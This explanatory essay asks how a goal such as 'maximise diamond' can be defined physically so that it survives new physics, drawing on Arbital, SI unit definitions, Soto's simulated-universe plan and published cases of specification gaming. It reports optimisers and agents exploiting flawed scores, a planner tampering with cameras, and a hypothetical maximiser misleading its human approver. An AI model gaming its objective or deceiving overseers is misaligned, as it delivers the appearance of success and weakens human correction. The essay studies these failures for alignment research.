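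Yudkowsky's time clause prevents this, because short-lived atoms add almost nothing to a total that builds up over billions of years. The best choice is carbon-12, the lightest isotope that lasts. Carbon-14 would be a poor choice because half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so whether it counts as carbon hardly affects what the agent does.

### Guinea pigs and chimpanzees

Re-description can matter much more when people care about what scientists are re-describing. In 1996, biologists argued in *Nature* that the guinea pig is not a rodent, because it was more distantly related to mice and rats than people had assumed. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte held that, given how people had used the word "rodent", neither answer was quite right or quite wrong. As far as Schloeder can tell, biologists have since gone back to classifying guinea pigs as rodents. If a city had told a machine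 to eliminate its rodents and to accept the latest classification, the machine would have spared children's guinea pigs in some years and killed them in others, although neither the animals nor the city's wishes had changed.

Yudkowsky regards the diamond maximiser's question about carbon-14 as exactly analogous to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of deserving the concern that people give one another. Someone who has thought only about whole human beings may have no trouble telling persons from everything else. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have many of the same parts but smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. Even if everyone agrees on these facts, they must still decide whether a new definition of "person" that lists the required parts should include chimpanzees.

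The isotope and chimpanzee questions have the same logical form, though people argued about how to treat apes long before they knew what a frontal cortex was. The new definition forces an answer, because a program has to assign chimpanzees some value, even if that value is a half. Someone who wants only diamond can answer the isotope question with "any isotope" and lose almost nothing. Any answer about chimpanzees loses more than that, and a designer who regards the new definition as a technical update may give one without noticing.

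### The objection to writing the definition by hand

A commenter on the Arbital page thought that designers cause most of this problem by fixing a model of the world and then writing the goal in its vocabulary. In this view, a machine that learns from experience what a programmer is can use the same learning to work out what a programmer is under a new theory of physics. More likely, its beliefs about programmers will adjust along with its beliefs about physics. According to a follow-up comment six months later, the problem is an artifact of the diamond example, which is so easy that people are tempted to write the answer in directly. People at MIRI, when pressed, reportedly gave a subtler justification that nobody had fully set out in public.

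This criticism of AIXI-atomic is hard to rebut. But today's language models learned about both diamonds and protons from text, and they don't conclude from nuclear physics that diamonds are unreal. Yudkowsky concedes that his example is unrealistic, and he offers the problem as one more reason not to write a goal by hand.

No one replied directly to the comments, but a partial answer is that a machine's concept of diamond may adjust well without its *goal* adjusting, because the goal still has to be connected to that concept. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted futures look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain the information that something has gone wrong, but the planner chooses actions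 by how good the predicted footage looks. De Blanc rejected goals defined by sensor readings for much the same reason, and the commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

Yudkowsky expects this problem to arise long before a revolution in physics, when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. An agent might stop listing the atoms in a crystal and store only its material and dimensions. A score that searches for type-6 tokens would then find none, even though the agent's physics had not changed.

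## Does it help to state the conditions under which a definition applies?

A designer may not need undiscovered physics to define diamond. Chemists described molecules accurately for decades without knowing about quarks. A definition written in terms of chemistry might likewise stay accurate after new discoveries in physics, as long as it applies only under conditions where chemistry works.

### Bonds and nuclei

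Chemistry can leave out deeper physics because the two involve very different energies. Breaking a carbon-carbon bond takes about 3.6 electronvolts (eV), where one eV is the energy an electron gains from one volt. A carbon-12 nucleus can absorb energy only in certain amounts. *Energy levels of 12C* (2017), a table from the American nuclear physics laboratory TUNL, lists the nucleus's first excited state at 4.43982 million eV, over a million times the energy of the bond. In ordinary chemistry, the nucleus therefore acts as a heavy point with six units of electric charge.

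Physicists call this separation of scales. The idea that deeper physics barely affects low-energy processes is called decoupling, and one formula gives the rough size of the effect:

true result = predicted result × [1 + c × (E/Λ)^n]

E is the energy of the process, and Λ is the energy at which the omitted physics starts to act directly. The number c is usually not far from 1, and n is usually 1 or 2. In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a version of this result for heavy particles in a broad class of theories. Heavy particles can also change the values of constants such as the electron's charge, but experimenters measure those constants, so chemists' predictions already include the change.

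For a carbon-carbon bond and the excited nucleus, E/Λ is about 8 × 10^-7, so the correction is less than one part in a million if n is 1 and one part in a trillion if n is 2. Undiscovered heavy particles should matter even less, because colliders have searched up to energies of around 10^12 eV. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The size of the nucleus, for example, shifts the energy of carbon's innermost electrons by about one part in 10 million, but the shift is nearly the same whether or not the atom is bonded. The formula also doesn't cover light particles that interact very weakly with matter.

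Arbital asks how anyone could define a carbon atom safely if protons are made of quarks and quarks might be made of something unknown. Decoupling gives a partial answer, because whatever lies beneath quarks has to produce the same nuclei and bonds that experiments have already measured at ordinary energies. There will still be nuclei with six units of charge and four carbon neighbours, so "four-bonded carbon" is much less likely than "humours" was to turn out to refer to nothing. The agent must still find those atoms in its new model of the world, which AIXI-atomic could not do.

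### A maximiser chooses the energy

The correction is small only while E is small, and a maximiser can choose E. The table shows the temperature at which a particle's typical heat energy reaches each level.

| Event | Energy | Matching temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motion at room temperature | 0.025 eV | 300 K |
| Breaking a carbon-carbon bond | 3.6 eV | 42,000 K |
| Removing carbon's last electron | 490 eV | 5.7 million K |
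| Exciting the carbon-12 nucleus | 4.4 million eV | 52 billion K |

The definition of diamond would fail long before nuclear physics mattered. Diamond melts at roughly a tenth of the temperature in the second row, because some atoms always have far more energy than is typical. Pressure has a similar effect, since squeezing diamond to 1 terapascal stores roughly 5 eV in each atom, more than the energy of a bond. Inside a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star, electrons move freely among the carbon nuclei, so there are no covalent bonds. Decoupling means the definition doesn't depend on the details of quarks, but it doesn't guarantee that "covalently bonded" makes sense everywhere an agent can put carbon.

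An agent has a reason to seek extreme conditions only if they raise its score. Some probably will, because a formula that is accurate under ordinary conditions can easily give too high a score under extreme ones.

Suppose an agent can't track every atom, so it counts any pure carbon denser than 3,400 kilograms per cubic metre as diamond. At ordinary pressure this works well, because diamond has a density of about 3,500 and graphite about 2,200. At high enough pressure, melted carbon is also dense enough to be counted as diamond.

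The designer could state the conditions under which the formula applies. When a system would fail catastrophically if its designers' physics were wrong, Arbital similarly advises them to "heavily mark that this is a relied-on assumption". The people who define units of measurement have been stating conditions for more than a century.

### The second and the metre

The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM) adopts the definitions in the International System of Units (SI), a committee called the CIPM prepares and interprets them, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes them.

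BIPM's *Decisions of the CGPM and the CIPM* (2019) records the conditions added to the definition of the metre. In 1889 the metre was the length of a particular platinum-iridium bar "at the temperature of melting ice". The 1927 definition added that the bar must be at standard atmospheric pressure and, because a bar sags slightly under its own weight, supported on two cylinders 571 millimetres apart.

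Since 1983 the metre has been defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The vacuum matters because, according to BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the metre in the SI* (2019), air slows light enough to cause an error of about 0.3 millimetres per metre.

General relativity required another condition on the definition of the metre. CIPM's *Revision of the practical realization of the definition of the metre* (2002) describes the metre as a unit of proper length, which is length measured by someone at rest relative to the object. The definition "applies only within a spatial extent sufficiently small" that differences in gravity across it don't matter. At the Earth's surface, the effect is about 1 part in 10^16 for each metre of height.

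The definition of the second has a similar history. CGPM (1967) defined the second as "the duration of 9 192 631 770 periods" of the radiation from a particular transition in the caesium-133 atom. In 1997 the CIPM affirmed that the definition refers to an atom "at rest at a thermodynamic temperature of 0 K". The wording in force since 2019 refers instead to the "unperturbed" atom. BIPM explains that this means an isolated atom undisturbed by any external field, including the heat radiation from a warm room.

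BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the second in the SI* (2019) specifies that the second is a unit of proper time, which is what Yudkowsky's score counts. The definition applies "in a small spatial domain which shares the motion of the caesium atom". His score meets this condition because it measures time separately for each carbon atom.

These conditions became important as clocks improved. By 2017 the best caesium clocks were accurate to almost 1 part in 10^16. BIPM notes that at that level laboratories can't ignore differences in gravity across the clock. Optics & Photonics News (2026) reports that an aluminium-ion clock completed in July 2025 has an uncertainty of 5.5 parts in 10^19. Raising the clock by about half a centimetre changes its rate by about that much.

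Isotopes caused a problem for the kelvin, as they did for carbon. The kelvin was once defined by the triple point of water, where ice, liquid and vapour coexist, and in 2005 the CIPM had to add a note specifying which isotopes the water should contain.

Even very careful physical definitions, such as those in the SI, can leave out variables that later turn out to matter. Metrologists had time to find these variables because nobody was searching for conditions that would make a second unusually long. But a maximiser could exploit a missing condition before anyone had measured its effect.

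The SI conditions also describe an ideal that no laboratory can reach. No real atom is completely at rest at 0 K, so no measurement would count if a score applied that condition literally. Laboratories instead measure real atoms and correct the results to what the ideal atom would have given, which works only where the theory behind the correction is reliable. For lengths over which gravity varies too much, the CIPM advises against timing light directly and refers users to an expert report.

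### Four rules for cases outside the conditions

A scoring rule has to give some value to matter that doesn't meet the stated conditions. The designer could extend the usual formula to it, score it as zero, subtract a penalty, or have the agent ask a person.

Suppose the agent uses the density test and can carry out only one of three projects. It can make 100 tonnes of diamond at ordinary pressure. It can make 120 tonnes of diamond deep inside a planet, at a pressure above the stated limit. Or it can crush 160 tonnes of carbon into a dense liquid that passes the test but contains no diamond. The penalty in the table is 50 points, and the person always answers correctly.

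| Rule | Score for ordinary diamond | Score for deep diamond | Score for crushed carbon | Real diamond produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the formula | 100 | 120 | 160 | 0 tonnes |
| Score zero | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 tonnes |
| Subtract a penalty | 100 | 70 | 110 | 0 tonnes |
| Ask a person | 100 | 120 | 0 | 120 tonnes |

Extending the formula gives the worst result because the agent chooses the project that the formula overstates most. The same rule would have produced 120 tonnes of diamond if the agent had been unable to make crushed carbon, so the rule could look safe with a weaker agent.

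A penalty of more than 60 points would make the agent choose ordinary diamond. But no fixed penalty would make it choose deep diamond, because crushed carbon would always score 40 points more than deep diamond. A single penalty per project also becomes less effective as the agent gains resources. With ten times as much material, crushed carbon would score 1,530 after a penalty of 70, while ordinary diamond would score 1,000.

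The designer could set the penalty per tonne instead, but she would have to know how much the formula can overstate the amount of diamond. If the penalty also applied to carbon that the agent hadn't put there, the agent would gain by removing carbon from the centres of stars, even without turning it into diamond.

Scoring zero loses only 20 tonnes in this example. For Yudkowsky's definition it would probably lose almost nothing, since the 23-kilometre balls that score best are cold and under little pressure. But the rule covers only the conditions the designer thought to list. If she limited temperature and pressure but forgot magnetic fields, the agent could still use fields strong enough to change how atoms bond. A general word like "unperturbed" would cover such fields, but a program would then need a rule for how much disturbance is too much.

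The zero should apply to particular pieces of matter and not to current chemical theory as a whole. Giving zero to a lump of carbon under too much pressure leaves the agent with plenty of other carbon to work on. But if the whole score depended on current chemistry being correct, an agent that became nearly certain that chemistry was wrong would fail in the same way as AIXI-atomic.

Asking a person gives the best result in the table, but only because the answer is always right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person would mistakenly approve the crushed carbon, and that the agent could still make deep diamond if she refused. Its expected score from asking is then:

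0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 120 = 124

This is more than the 120 the agent would get from deep diamond alone, so it asks in case she makes the mistake. It would also gain by showing her a misleading sample. If a refusal left it with nothing, it would ask about crushed carbon only when the chance of approval was above 75%. Penalizing the agent for refused requests would discourage some attempts to mislead her, but also honest questions.

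Arbital points out that if an agent's instructions define the person it should ask as something made of carbon atoms, a change in the agent's model of physics could leave it unable to find her. Careful definitions can also take years to agree on. In *Resolution 5* (2022), the CGPM asked for proposals by 2026 on which atoms should define the next version of the second, with a final decision in 2030. Dimarcq confirms in *Redefinition of the Second* (2026) that 2030 is still the target, provided that metrologists agree on an option and it meets all the mandatory criteria.

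The safest approach is probably to score unfamiliar conditions as zero until people have studied them and decided to extend the range. The agent would have little reason to push for an extension if it could make nearly as much diamond without one.

### Searching simulated universes

Martín Soto proposed a plan that depends heavily on both the physics and the definition being right. He was answering an application question for an alignment research programme that let him assume a computer with unlimited computing power. The computer would simulate the future of the universe for every possible machine design, calculate how much diamond each one led to, and build the design that produced the most.

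Physicists would write a simulator using the best available laws of physics. Known facts and sensor readings would then narrow down which simulated universe matched ours. If several still matched, the computer would average their diamond totals. Each candidate design would be a different memory state for a supercomputer sealed in a box. The simulation would open the box at a chosen moment and follow the consequences.

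The number of candidates would be enormous, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192, or about 10^2466, possible settings. If the score were wrongly high for only one setting in 10^1000, the search would still come across about 10^1466 such settings. Soto accepts that if the score deviates "even slightly" from what people want, the size of the search will create a great deal of adversarial pressure, though he says this needn't lead to a universe with little diamond.

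He still expects the score to be right with very high probability, mainly because physicists could make it strict. A strict score might not count some diamonds, but only real diamond would raise it.

### A score that never overcounts

A strict score offers a better guarantee than one that is merely accurate on average. Let V(x) be the real amount of diamond that option x produces and S(x) its score, where S(x) is never greater than V(x). Let a be the option with the highest score and b the one that produces the most diamond. If the score recognises at least a fraction f of the diamond in b, then:

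V(a) ≥ S(a) ≥ S(b) ≥ f × V(b)

A score that counts 90% of the diamond in the best outcome therefore guarantees at least 90% of the most diamond possible, however many options the agent searches. This holds even if the score counts none of the diamond in any other option.

Diamond suits this approach because its crystals are uniform. A designer could count only atoms surrounded by perfect crystal for several nanometres in every direction. That would exclude atoms near the surface, but in a ball with a radius of 23 kilometres, the outer 3 nanometres contain only about 4 in every 10^13 atoms. The designer could also exclude high pressures, high temperatures and any disputed type of bond.

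A stricter distance limit for bonds can admit atoms that a looser limit would exclude, because the definition of diamond requires exactly four neighbours. If an atom has six carbon neighbours, two of them slightly further away than the rest, a stricter limit might exclude those two and leave exactly four, so the atom would start to count as diamond. A safer rule would require four neighbours within a tight limit, such as 1.60 Å, and no other carbon atom within a wider one, such as 2.30 Å. Ordinary diamond passes both tests, since its second-nearest neighbours are 2.52 Å away.

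Soto's simulator might be too coarse to measure such distances. He suggests adding a rough atomic model wherever the simulator finds a lot of carbon, though he calls this highly speculative. The simulator could instead recognise diamond by its large-scale properties, or assume that a certain process always turns a certain material into diamond. He admits that the last method might produce a machine that maximises the process instead of the diamond. These substitutes would lose much of the strictness his argument depends on.

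The simulator can also be wrong about which events will happen. Soto expects the plan to miss opportunities that depend on undiscovered physics, because a design that used them would fail in the simulation. That error is fairly harmless, since it only reduces the amount of diamond. But the simulator may also contain a false law that makes diamond too easy to produce. A design that relied on that law would score very well in the simulation but produce little diamond in reality, so the score would no longer be strict.

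Soto has two defences against errors in the simulator. He would test each design in many slightly altered universes and average the results, which favours machines that can adapt. He also argues that the design must fit in a box smaller than the Earth, so it can't depend on millions of detailed facts about distant places. Both should help against small, scattered errors, but they do little against a simple false law that all the simulations share, because a design could exploit that law using very little memory.

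He also suggests stopping the search once a design reaches, for example, 80% of the maximum possible amount of diamond. He offers this as protection against the problem he considers most worrying, which is that simulated agents might try to take over the computer. Stopping early would also give the search less time to find errors in the score, but the first design to pass 80% could still be one that exploits an error.

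Soto gave the plan about a 30% chance of success if he had considered all the important problems. He thought he had probably missed some, so he lowered the figure to at most 15%. This is a personal estimate for the whole scheme, including the simulator and the search, so it doesn't imply that a strict definition of diamond has only a 15% chance of being right. He also acknowledged that the scheme can't work without its impossible computer.

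A strict score would be much riskier if the goal were to protect people, because the agent would have no reason to protect anyone its definition of "person" didn't cover.

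## What have real optimisers done with exactly stated physical objectives?

Researchers often run searches that maximise a speed, an energy or some other physical quantity, though no real computer could search every possible machine design for the one that makes the most diamond. When the best-scoring design is absurd, they usually work out why and report whether the fault was in the definition or the simulator.

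### Falling creatures and stacked atoms

Digital evolution is a search method in which a program scores a batch of designs, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who use it. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and scored each one by its average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like wriggle, but they grew tall and stiff and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

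This was over-inclusion. A real tower also moves fast as it falls, so the simulator was accurate, but Sims didn't want falling to count as walking. He fixed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump and had to revise the objective more than once. He first scored creatures by how high their centre of gravity got, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging that block into the air.

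Some of Sims's swimming creatures exploited errors in his simulator, which calculated movement in short steps and accumulated errors when anything moved quickly. By twitching small body parts, these creatures gained energy from the errors and swam at impossible speeds. Robert Feldt met a similar problem when he evolved a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. The controller scored almost perfectly by producing a force too large for the computer to store, which the program recorded as zero.

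In the case closest to diamond, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new molecule like the buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. After the physicists ruled this out, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The model was probably not valid for atoms that occupy the same place, since few people would test it on them.

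Newer methods behave in much the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes 26 more anecdotes from across machine learning. In one, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The seekers found that they could climb on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found an angle at which they could push a ramp through a wall, where the seekers couldn't use it.

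### Solar panels that float

In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for structures that collect more sunlight than a flat solar panel on the same area of roof. Flat panels do badly when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on the longest day of the year in Boston, a flat panel catches about a third of the light it would catch if it faced the sun. In 2012, other researchers proposed an open cube with solar cells on its floor and four walls, which collects more than twice as much energy in a day as a flat panel.

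The score was the electrical energy that a structure would produce in Boston on 21 June 2011. The simulator divides each panel into small cells and traces a line from the centre of each cell to the sun. If no other panel is in the way, the cell's power is:

P = I × cos θ × A × T × η

Here, I is the strength of the sunlight, which falls as the light passes through more air, and θ is the angle between the sunlight and a line perpendicular to the panel. A is the cell's area, T is the share of light that gets through the transparent cover, and η is the efficiency, fixed at 12%. The simulator adds light that arrives after one reflection, repeats the calculation every six minutes from sunrise to sunset, and adds up the power over the day.

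A language model searched for designs by reading a program that generated a structure, along with its score, and rewriting the program to raise the score. It soon found designs about four times as good as the flat panel, but several of their panels hung in mid-air near the top of the permitted space, where light could pass underneath them and reach other panels. The formula did not require panels to be supported.

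A coding agent called Antigravity spotted the fault and proposed a connectivity test. The test starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. If it can't reach every panel, the structure gets a heavy penalty.

The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. When two surfaces were that close together, rounding errors made the simulator miss one of them and record no shadow. Light passed through solid panels, and several panels collected the same sunlight. The search also tried placing panels outside the permitted space to avoid shadows. Brenner and colleagues penalised overlaps, enforced the boundaries, and searched again under three different limits on panel area.

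| Structure | Panel area allowed (flat panel = 1) | Energy in the day (mW·h) | Energy (flat panel = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| Roof on two walls | 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube, designed by people | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| Box open to the south, with a dividing wall | 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted grid | 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

The best design beats the cube by 2.9% with the same panel area. This improvement is real but small, far below the factor of four that the floating panels seemed to offer. The roof on two walls may be more useful, since it gives 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel area.

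The tilted grid did slightly worse than the divided box, although the search could use four times as much panel area. Brenner and colleagues suggest that crowded panels shade one another so much that extra area stops helping. That is plausible, but any structure that stays within the smaller area limit also stays within the larger one. So unless the rules required more panels, the search with the larger limit missed a better design. A stronger search might also have found more faults in the score.

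The designs that remained after the patches still closely fit the wording of the goal. The grid tilts south by 19 degrees, the sun's angle from the vertical at noon on that day in Boston, but in late December that angle is about 66 degrees. The score also leaves out light scattered by clouds and sky. Brenner and colleagues chose a single day for illustration, so none of this misled them, but someone who wanted power all year would need a different score.

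### Crystals that were new only on paper

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, trained a generator to propose crystals that are stable, unique (different from its other proposals) and novel (absent from databases). They tried five versions of the reward, and the generator exploited every one.

The first reward favoured crystals whose atoms moved very little as they settled in a simulation. The generator produced crystals that met this criterion but had implausible energies. The next reward favoured low formation energy, which measures how strongly a crystal holds together compared with its pure elements. The share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, because fluorine bonds strongly with many metals. But most of these crystals weren't stable, because they could have released a lot of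 energy by turning into other compounds. Both rewards were exact physical quantities that didn't match the intended target.

The third version used energy above the hull, where the hull is the lowest energy per atom that any mixture of known materials can reach with the same proportions of elements as the crystal. A crystal on the hull has an energy above the hull of zero. A crystal above it could release energy by breaking up, although it may last a long time if the difference is small.

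For example, suppose the elements A and B each have an energy of 0, and a known compound AB has an energy of −0.40 eV per atom. A crystal of A₃B could separate into equal numbers of atoms of pure A and of AB, which would average −0.20. If the crystal's energy is −0.15, it is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. But if AB were missing from the database, the crystal would appear to be 0.15 below the hull and would look like an important discovery.

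A machine-learned potential, a program trained to predict energies from the positions of atoms, did the calculations. At first the reward had no limit, so a crystal scored higher the further it fell below the hull. The generator converged on a narrow family of lithium-oxygen crystals that the potential placed far below the hull. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to errors in the potential and a shortage of known materials for comparison.

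They responded by giving every crystal on or below the hull the same stability score. In the final version, any crystal more than 0.1 eV per atom below it gets the lowest stability score, since such a figure almost certainly means that the potential has failed. For a crystal whose composition doesn't recur too often, the final reward is:

reward = −E + N + 0.4 × D

E is the energy above the hull, limited to between 0 and 1. N rewards novelty and uniqueness, and D rewards crystals that make the batch more varied. Both range from 0 to 1.

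With the limit in place, the generator drifted to combinations of oxygen and fluorine for which the database held few known materials. A hull with few materials on it is easy to get close to, so Prakash and colleagues set the training program not to evaluate any crystal with fewer than 12 known materials on or very near its hull.

Abstaining caused the last exploit. The training program compares each crystal with the average of its group, then makes the choices behind above-average crystals more likely and those behind below-average ones less likely. An abstention changes nothing. During training, the share of crystals in this safe area rose from 19% to 58%, and nearly all the growth came from crystals of a single element. Magnesium, for instance, normally packs in a hexagonal pattern, but the generator proposed a cubic one. The cubic version has an energy close to the hull and matches no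 database entry, so a standard benchmark counts it as a new material.

The final guard gives every single-element crystal the lowest stability score instead of abstaining. The table shows how many of 2,500 generated crystals passed the benchmark, which requires them to be unique, novel and no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull.

| | Before training | Trained without the single-element guard | Trained with all the guards |
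|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the benchmark | 336 (13.4%) | 939 (37.6%) | 1,138 (45.5%) |
| Of these, single elements | 7 (2.1%) | 502 (53.5%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Of these, compounds | 329 | 437 | 1,134 |
| Of these, with at least 12 known materials near the hull | about 263 | about 344 | about 871 |

Without the guard, the pass rate almost tripled but the number of compounds rose by only a third. With it, the number of compounds more than tripled, as did the number of passes with enough known materials for a fair comparison. However, the improvement was entirely in crystals that are nearly stable. The number of new, fully stable crystals went from 8 before training to 7 afterwards.

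The benchmark's potentials overlap with the one used in the reward, so the generator could have learned to exploit their shared errors. To check this, Prakash and colleagues ran quantum-mechanical calculations on crystals from several versions of the generator. For the 67 crystals with enough known materials near the hull, the calculations and the potential agreed in 63 cases on whether the crystal was within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. For the final generator alone, they agreed on 20 of 22. The two methods differed by 0.016 eV per atom on average across the 67 crystals.

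### Which faults better physics would remove

Exploits that would still score well in a perfect simulator, with the goal definition unchanged, are cases of over-inclusion, and the rest are model errors.

| Exploit | What a perfect simulator would report | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Towers that fall over | The same burst of speed | Over-inclusion |
| Pole that tips over instead of jumping | The same height | Over-inclusion |
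| Twitching swimmers | Ordinary speed | Model error |
| Overflowing brake force | A violent stop | Model error |
| Carbon atoms at one point | A very high energy | Model error |
| Surfing on boxes, ramps pushed through walls | No such movement | Model error |
| Floating solar panels | The same sunlight, if something held them up | Over-inclusion |
| Panels outside the permitted space | The same sunlight | Over-inclusion |
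| Slivers and stacked panels | Panels in shadow | Model error |
| Crystals whose atoms hardly move | The same small movement | Over-inclusion |
| Strongly bonded fluorides | The same strong bonds | Over-inclusion |
| Lithium-oxygen crystals | Energies not far below the hull | Model error |
| Oxygen-fluorine crystals with few rivals | Stable rivals missing from the database | Model error |
| Single elements in new packings | Nearly the same energies | Over-inclusion |

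Some of these cases are debatable. Brenner and colleagues say that the floating panels violate the laws of physics, and a simulator with gravity would make them fall. But a panel on a thin glass rod would stay up and collect almost as much light, so simulating gravity would remove one version of the exploit and leave another that a builder might dislike just as much. The connectivity test has a similar gap, because it checks whether panels touch, not whether the structure could survive a storm.

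Quantum calculations on two of the oxygen-fluorine crystals gave almost the same energies as the potential, so more accurate energies wouldn't fix this model error. Someone would have to work out which competing materials are missing from the hull and add them.

Dharna and colleagues also separate flawed objectives from flawed environments, but note that the label can depend on the repair. In one of their stories, agents learning to fight battles in the video game *StarCraft II* walked out of the area where the training program controlled them. The game's computer player then took over and fought well for them. Dharna and colleagues list this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary. They would have called it a flaw in the objective if the researchers had penalised the agents instead. Asking what a perfect simulator would show avoids this difficulty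 for physical goals, because the answer doesn't depend on how anyone repairs the fault.

The single-element crystals allow a direct test of whether more accurate physics would remove the exploit. Prakash and colleagues ran quantum calculations on seven of them from a version without the guard, and six still came within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. The more accurate calculations made little difference because the original energies were already about right. The benchmark's definition of a new material had not excluded new packings of known elements.

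Searches on real equipment can still go wrong, even though they don't depend on a simulator. Dharna and colleagues also retell how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a real electronic circuit to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. The winning circuit scored nearly perfectly without generating a steady signal. It had become a radio receiver, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds used for scoring.

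A trained controller for an experimental fusion reactor also met its stated objective. It amazed the physicists by keeping the plasma stable, but it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked its developers not to use that strategy again, and the developers retrained the controller without those coils.

### Patching in practice

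Much of this evidence is encouraging for someone who wants to define diamond by its atoms. Most of these exploits were easy to recognise once someone examined the design instead of the score. Researchers could usually trace a fault to one term in a formula or one step in a program, and change it. After a few patches, the solar search beat a human design and the crystal generator produced three times as many plausible compounds.

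The gains can also appear in an independent check. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesigned a stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open. The goal was to lower the 90th percentile of the strain in the stent's bends, within limits on how far the stent could narrow, shorten or gain metal. In 15 simulations, the model lowered this figure by 32%. The team tested an earlier design, which had lowered it by 25%, in a more detailed simulator that the model had never used. There, the strain was 14% lower than in the original stent.

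A 90th percentile doesn't depend on how bad the worst tenth of the bends are, so a design could have scored well by concentrating strain in a few of them. That doesn't seem to have happened. In the detailed simulator, the most damaged spot had 63% less damage than in the original.

Some designers look for faults before they train anything. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) is a set of tasks in which language models design instruments that guide beams of neutrons. A simulator traces the neutrons and calculates the score, with no language model acting as judge. Ding and Do still found nine ways to score without designing anything. They now test each new type of task with a fixed answer, simple rules that copy numbers from the instructions, and solutions to other tasks. Four of their own task designs failed these tests.

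They also use a law of physics to set an upper limit in some tasks. Mirrors and guides that add no energy can't concentrate neutrons beyond a certain density, so any design with a reported intensity more than 10% above the limit fails. Such a limit can catch a model error that nobody has diagnosed. In the solar study, no real structure could collect more light than enters the space around it. A limit based on this would have caught the slivers if their reported light collection had been exaggerated enough, but it wouldn't have caught the floating panels, which stay within it.

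Patches also have drawbacks. The single-element guard would reject diamond, which consists only of carbon and is a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom above graphite. If nobody had ever seen a diamond, this reward would have steered the generator away from it. Prakash and colleagues also tried penalising every crystal with too few known materials near its hull, which cut the pass rate to 33.6%. However, the number of passes with enough known materials for a fair comparison was only slightly lower, at about 811 compared with about 871 under the narrower guard.

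The main reason for caution is that people were in charge of every repair. The crystal generator produced about 48,000 crystals in training, each solar search with tighter area limits tried around 200 designs, and the stent took 15 simulations. Researchers could inspect the top-scoring results and knew roughly what a sensible one should look like. Dharna and colleagues warn that manual inspection can't keep up with the number and variety of exploits that more capable systems may find.

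One of their examples shows that a goal definition can have a loophole even if weaker searches never found it. In the video game *NetHack*, agents had to reach a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon. One agent stayed on the first level and ate a hallucinogenic mould, until a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle. The game's scoring program counted this as success. Earlier methods had attempted the same task without finding the trick, and the researchers suspected that their method found it because it explored more thoroughly.

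All these searches also either produced designs or controlled equipment that someone could switch off. A floating solar panel existed only as a computer file, so Brenner and colleagues could add a rule and start again. If a diamond maximiser acted on the first version of its score, people might notice a flaw like the single-element loophole only after the maximiser had used up the carbon.

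## How do informal descriptions hold up when they are optimised?

A word like "diamond" draws on knowledge that the scores in the crystal and solar searches lacked. People expect a diamond to be hard, conduct heat well, split white light into colours and consist of carbon. A strange object that passes one of these tests usually fails others. Glass sparkles but scratches easily, graphite is carbon but is soft, and the rubber in chewing gum gets a partial score on the bond count but fails nearly every other test. Asking for diamonds and relying on all these expectations might therefore produce fewer odd results than counting bonds.

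### What a language model knows about diamond

Language models have learned these links from text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could describe diamond's crystal structure, its hardness, and its uses in cutting tools and jewellery. This suggests that an agent built around a language model would have little trouble understanding its goal. If it later adopted a new theory of physics, it could look for whatever fitted the same facts about diamond, and with thousands of facts to match, probably only one thing would. This goes further than the earlier objection to hard-coded definitions by suggesting how the agent would find diamond again.

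A language model could also help write a better physical definition. It could generate questions for the designer, such as whether to count atoms next to a crystal defect or how much carbon-14 to allow. A crystallographer and a jeweller could then check the result. The definition would probably still contain mistakes, but people could keep finding and fixing them.

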